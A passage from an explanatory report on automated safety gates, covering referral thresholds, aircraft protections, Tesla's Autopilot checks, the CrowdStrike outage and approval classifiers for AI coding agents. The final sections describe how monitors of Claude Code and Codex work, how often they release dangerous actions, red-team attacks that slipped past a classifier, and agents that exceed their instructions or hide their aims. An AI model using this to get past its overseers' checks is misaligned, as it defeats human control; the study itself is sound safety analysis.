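In the fact-checking experiment, hiding uncertain estimates made no significant difference. Participants gave too much weight to their own information and so moved too little towards the AI's answer, which is the opposite of the problem that McLaughlin and Spiess describe. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight, and the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Withholding uncertain estimates makes most sense where an organisation has evidence that its operators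 follow uncertain advice too readily.

According to the model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), designers should withhold a weak AI's signal, show a moderately good AI's signal, and let a strong AI decide alone.

### Who chooses when a gate decides

A referral gate takes some decisions away from operators. In the Dutch study, the program alone would have made 19 per cent of the decisions to recall a woman, so no radiologist could be at fault for a mistake in one of those recalls.

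A person still has to choose the threshold. The Dutch researchers set theirs before the test, and in Pesenti and colleagues' methods the user enters the share of cases to refer. In a hospital, the vendor or a governance committee might choose it. The launch choice then moves from the operator at the moment of action to whoever sets the conditions beforehand.

The earlier method of averaging over the order of repair can also include the person who sets the threshold. Suppose a hospital sets the high threshold, so its gate refers 400 cases and there are 92 errors in total. The best attainable staff would err on 10 per cent of referred cases instead of 20. Correcting the threshold first prevents 20 errors, and improving the staff then prevents another 20. Improving the staff first prevents all 40, and correcting the threshold then prevents no more. Averaged over the two orders, the staff account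 for 30 of the 40 avoidable errors and the threshold-setter for 10.

That division is unfair to the staff if they err on 20 per cent only because 400 cases are too many. If they would err on 10 per cent of a pile of 200, changing the threshold alone would prevent all 40 errors, and the two shares would be equal. As with the nurses who ignored false alarms, the staff's error rate partly reflects a setting they did not choose.

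The fielding organisation also chooses a gate's exceptions in advance. The invented hospital with the infection alarm could have programmed a gate to refer every transplant patient to a nurse, whatever the alarm showed. Leaving out that exception would be the fielding organisation's failure.

The right to override determines how much choice the operator keeps. An operator who cannot override a hard block is not responsible when it stops a correct action. If anyone can dismiss a block with one click, it is in practice a warning, and the operator's judgement matters. Allegheny County's rule fell between the two, because screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory investigation and so shared the choice with the supervisor.

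A bad threshold can do more damage than a bad operator because it applies to every case until someone changes it. It is also easier to investigate, because investigators can retest it on old cases in a way they cannot retest an operator's judgement. If the organisation keeps the aid's answers and confidence scores, they can rerun those cases at a different threshold and count how many decisions the gate would have released.

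## Automated gates in aircraft, cars and software

Airbus flight computers impose a hard limit on any control input that would overstress the aircraft or make it stall. Boeing has traditionally preferred warnings, which a pilot can override. Kahn and colleagues note that the two companies build virtually every large airliner in the Western world and that both have good safety records. They think either approach can work if the maker applies it consistently and tells pilots about any exceptions.

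A hard limit works only while the computer has reliable measurements. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched off, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. The crew then stalled it despite repeated warnings, and all 228 people on board died. Kahn and colleagues blame both human error and a confusing number of alerts. The protection may also have contributed, because it had made stalls so rare that pilots had little practice in recognising one. As with a referral gate, the result depended on how well people handled the cases the machine passed to them.

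### Ground-collision avoidance and launch zones

The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which entered service on the F-16 in 2014, takes control for a few seconds of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. Its computer detects the danger by comparing the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It then rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited it with saving at least ten aircraft.

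That count depends on judging what would have happened without the system. The unconscious student would almost certainly have crashed, but a distracted pilot might have looked up in time. The count also leaves out unnecessary interventions, which could be dangerous in a low-level fight. The designers tried to limit these by making the system wait until an alert pilot would normally have reacted. The pilot can also override the system.

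Preventing crashes into terrain suits an automated gate better than most tasks do, because hills do not move, the aircraft can measure its own height and speed, and an unneeded climb usually does little harm compared with a crash.

Modern fighters also have the "in-envelope" indicator that Ault's team wanted for the F-4. The display in front of the pilot shows the missile's maximum and minimum range against the current target, updates them as both aircraft move, and gives a cue to shoot. The pilot can usually fire without the cue. On the American Apache helicopter, the system holds fire if a shot is likely to miss, but the crew can override it by pulling the trigger harder. If firing would endanger the helicopter, pulling harder has no effect.

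### Warsaw and the 737 MAX

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died. The crew tried to slow down, but for nine seconds the aircraft's logic did not register that it had landed.

The A320's logic guarded against reverse thrust in flight, which destroyed a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in 1991. It allowed reverse thrust only when both main landing legs carried weight. The spoilers, wing panels that press the aircraft onto the runway, could deploy only under the same condition or when wheels on both sides were spinning fast. At Warsaw the pilots had banked slightly to allow for a crosswind they had been told to expect, so the right leg touched down first. Its wheels skidded on the wet surface. By the time the left leg came down, the aircraft had used more than half of the 2,800-metre runway, and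 the wheel brakes took effect a few seconds after that.

Investigators mainly blamed the crew, who had landed fast and with a tailwind when they could have gone around for another attempt. They also cited the design features that limited the use of the brakes. Both findings are reasonable, because a different decision by the crew would have prevented the accident, but once on the runway they could not override the computer. Airbus later reduced the weight required on each landing-gear leg.

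The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software pushed the nose down to prevent a stall if the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but the software used only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, a false reading from one sensor on each of two aircraft made the software push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Suppose two sensors fail independently, each on one occasion in 1,000. A gate that acts on a single sensor will act wrongly about once in 1,000 occasions and fail to act when needed equally often. A gate that requires both sensors to agree will act wrongly about once in a million occasions but fail to act when needed about twice in 1,000. The A320's designers accepted more failures to act because reverse thrust in the air was so dangerous, while Boeing accepted more wrong actions because it expected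 pilots to correct them.

Boeing had assumed that a pilot would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, which would have been catastrophic in a real flight. Kahn and colleagues quote American accident investigators, who found that the crews in the two crashes and an earlier near-crash responded differently from one another and not as Boeing had assumed. Many pilots did not know that the software existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. The safety case therefore relied on a catch rate that nobody had shown ordinary crews could achieve.

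The day before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and its pilots landed safely after switching off the motor that was moving the tail, with help from a third pilot riding in the cockpit. Boeing's revised software compares the readings from both sensors, does nothing if they disagree, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilot can pull it up.

### Tesla's checks on attention

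Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed but needs a driver to watch the road, so its gate has to check whether the driver is doing so. Before the December 2023 recall, it did this largely by sensing whether the driver's hands were turning the wheel slightly.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These collisions killed 14 people.

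For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard:

| Time visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

A car at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 150 metres in five seconds. On a dry road, a driver who reacts within a second and a half could stop in roughly 115 metres, so more than half of these drivers probably had enough time to stop. But in 82 per cent of 135 crashes, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

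Fortune (2023) reports that in 37 of 43 Tesla crashes with detailed data, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the final second, which met Tesla's standard for attention. Some drivers may have grabbed the wheel only when they saw the crash coming. Even so, a hand on the wheel is poor evidence that the driver is looking at the road, so the gate kept letting inattentive drivers continue.

These accident records, like others, leave out the people who corrected the machine in time. Crash rates would be better evidence, but Tesla mostly receives data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. NHTSA therefore also compared Autopilot with other makers' systems, and found Tesla unusual in combining a weak attention check with a system that drivers could use in many conditions. NHTSA's closing summary describes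 a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

Autopilot also discouraged drivers from helping to steer. Its automatic steering switched off if a driver turned the wheel firmly enough, whereas other makers' systems paused and then resumed. In 55 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off automatic steering by accident while cruise control kept the car moving, and 43 of these crashes happened within five seconds. Like the Patriot officer who did not realise that a ready launcher would fire, these drivers misunderstood which parts of the system were active.

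Besides adding alerts, the recall update suspended drivers from automatic steering if they repeatedly failed the checks. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* stresses that the update did not disable the feature. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new investigation, and its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) listed 20 crashes in updated cars. Part of the update was closer to a warning than a block, because the owner had to opt in and drivers could easily reverse it.

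The 20 crashes do not establish whether the update worked. They fall into the three main types that NHTSA had studied, and its review of reports from August 2022 to August 2023 had found 216 crashes of those types. At that rate, there would have been nearly 80 in the first four and a half months after the recall. But the lower count may not be due to the update, because not every car had received it, reports were still arriving, and nobody had counted the miles that drivers covered with Autopilot on.

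NHTSA's own tests are less encouraging. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The test is narrow, but it is relevant because a car with a covered camera has to rely on the steering wheel to monitor the driver.

By January 2026 Tesla had updated 98.8 per cent of the 2.03 million recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure attention, and drivers may learn to answer a reminder faster without watching the road more. In March 2026 NHTSA moved a separate investigation of Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system to a stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*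 (2026).

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

The CrowdStrike update passed the company's automatic release test. It contained rules for recognising attacks, and one rule required a 21st piece of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. The program tried to read past the end of its list, which crashed Windows. Earlier updates had worked because none of them used the 21st item. The test missed the problem because its designers had also assumed that there would be 21. The Navy's depth recorder at Newport had similarly shared an error with the device it tested.

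CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many computers that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

CrowdStrike had sent the file of new rules to all its customers at once, including those who deliberately ran an older version of the program. No operator decided whether to launch it. If the company had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It has since adopted staged releases for such updates and given customers more control over when they install them.

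### When a person checks after the software

Passing a release test can reassure the people who might be expected to catch what the test misses. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used an AI coding agent to write short programs. Some of the agent's programs contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

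Participants fixed the hidden mistake in only 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed it, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

The share of mistakes that participants fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. This suggests that feedback helps, but practice could explain some of the gain. A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the attentional account of complacency would predict this pattern.

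### Approval prompts for AI agents

Coding agents also run commands, and a bad command can delete a database or publish a password. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before running most commands. Users approved 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

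A high approval rate is not proof of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposed, so they could be critical when a question seemed to deserve thought. To measure their catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each person's session with a clearly dangerous command. It then gave the same commands to a classifier, a program that decides whether to allow an action. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

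| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. If a person had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the two together would have caught only 89.6 per cent, because the testers caught just six of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed.

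That estimate may be too low for someone who sees few requests. The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything they owned, so people guarding their own files might do better.

Evidence from real use also favours the classifier, but it is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users had chosen the mode themselves, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier jobs.

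Approving every command is also tedious enough that many people stop doing it. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Experienced users in effect move from approving each action to monitoring the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that they interrupt more often when something looks unusual.

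### When a classifier decides

In Claude Code's "auto mode", low-risk actions such as reading a file run immediately, while a classifier checks riskier ones in up to two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the case more carefully and makes the final decision. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

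Anthropic tested the blocking of harmless actions on 10,000 real ones by its own staff, and the release of dangerous actions on 52 real cases:

| | Dangerous actions released | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

Suppose that ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would release about one of them and block 849 harmless actions. Both stages together would release about two and block 40 harmless actions. The second stage therefore lets through about one more dangerous action but avoids about 800 false blocks, which is worthwhile unless a false release is at least about 800 times as bad as a false block. A false release is probably not that bad on a hobby project, but it easily could be on a bank's servers. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

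On the same assumption, about five of every six blocks would be mistakes, similar to the proportion of the hospital's sepsis alarms that were false. A false block is usually much less disruptive than a false alarm to a nurse, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries a safer route without interrupting anyone. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

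OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most actions in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. A second AI agent reviews its requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the results with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so people were interrupted three times instead of 720.

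The reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of real requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users did, yet it denied 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent dangerously exceeded its instructions. An approval rate alone is therefore very weak evidence of how safe a gate is. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer does not guarantee security and would not reliably stop a model deliberately hiding its aims.

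These rates apply only to the kinds of action that the developers tested. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of unsafe actions, and its classifier blocked 31.9 per cent of the safe actions it examined. Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's figure of 17 per cent, because their tasks were different. They also ran the test before Anthropic strengthened the classifier later that year. The results still suggest that a company whose staff give vague instructions should not expect the published rates.

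Whether 17 per cent is acceptable depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic calls it a substantial improvement on running the agent with no checks, but "arguably a regression" from careful approval of every action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with no checks, and the trial with 1,053 testers suggests that few people stay careful for long when approving every action. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

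### Gated software and weapons

Developers can learn from a software gate's mistakes much faster than the Navy could learn from the Sparrow's, because software can record every request, decision and reason. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions* reports that OpenAI keeps such logs for Codex as an audit trail. Engineers can run a new version of the gate on the recorded cases before anyone relies on it, whereas nobody can fire the same missile again with a different pilot.

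Software developers can also repair a gate within weeks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking Anthropic's auto mode and gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks. After Anthropic changed the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

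Large logs are less useful for measuring rare dangers. Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary actions to test but only 52 real dangerous ones. With so few cases, the true rate of false releases could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Artificial cases can fill the gap only if they resemble the real ones, but Anthropic's classifier did much better on 1,000 artificial data leaks, releasing 5.7 per cent of them.

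A shared gate also concentrates failures. Suppose 1,000 operators each independently have a 1 per cent chance of making a serious mistake on any given day. On average ten will do so, and there will be more than 20 on fewer than one day in 500. If one program makes the decision for all of them and has a 1 per cent chance of failing each day, the average is still ten, but all 1,000 failures happen together, on about one day in 100. Staged releases reduce this risk when a fault appears quickly, as CrowdStrike's would have. They give less protection against a threshold that is slightly too loose, because the first group of users may see no harm for months.

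Weapons also have this problem. Every Patriot battery with the same software had the same overly broad criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile. An army may need years to test and distribute a correction, while a software company can often withdraw a bad version the same day.

Withdrawing a software version does not undo what it has already done. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that makes many actions reversible. It runs each command in a sandbox, examines the effects, and then either keeps them or restores the earlier state. On one set of tasks, 6.7 per cent ended in harm with the gate, compared with at least 14.8 per cent under six existing systems. On another set, 7.8 per cent ended in harm with the gate, compared with at least 35.3 per cent under the existing systems, and the gate blocked 1 per cent of matching harmless tasks.

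This works only for effects that stay inside the sandbox, so Wu and colleagues turned off the sandbox's connection to the outside world. Nobody can undo the leak of a password once a stranger has copied it, and a payment or an email may also be irreversible. For such actions, a coding agent is in much the same position as a missile crew, and the gate has to make the right decision before the action happens.

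If a gate cannot determine whether a coding agent should delete a company's records, it can hold the command until someone has read it properly. That person is more likely to do so if the gate has not already sent 50 questions that day. An air-defence crew facing a real missile cannot wait like this, because holding fire for too long has the same result as deciding not to shoot.
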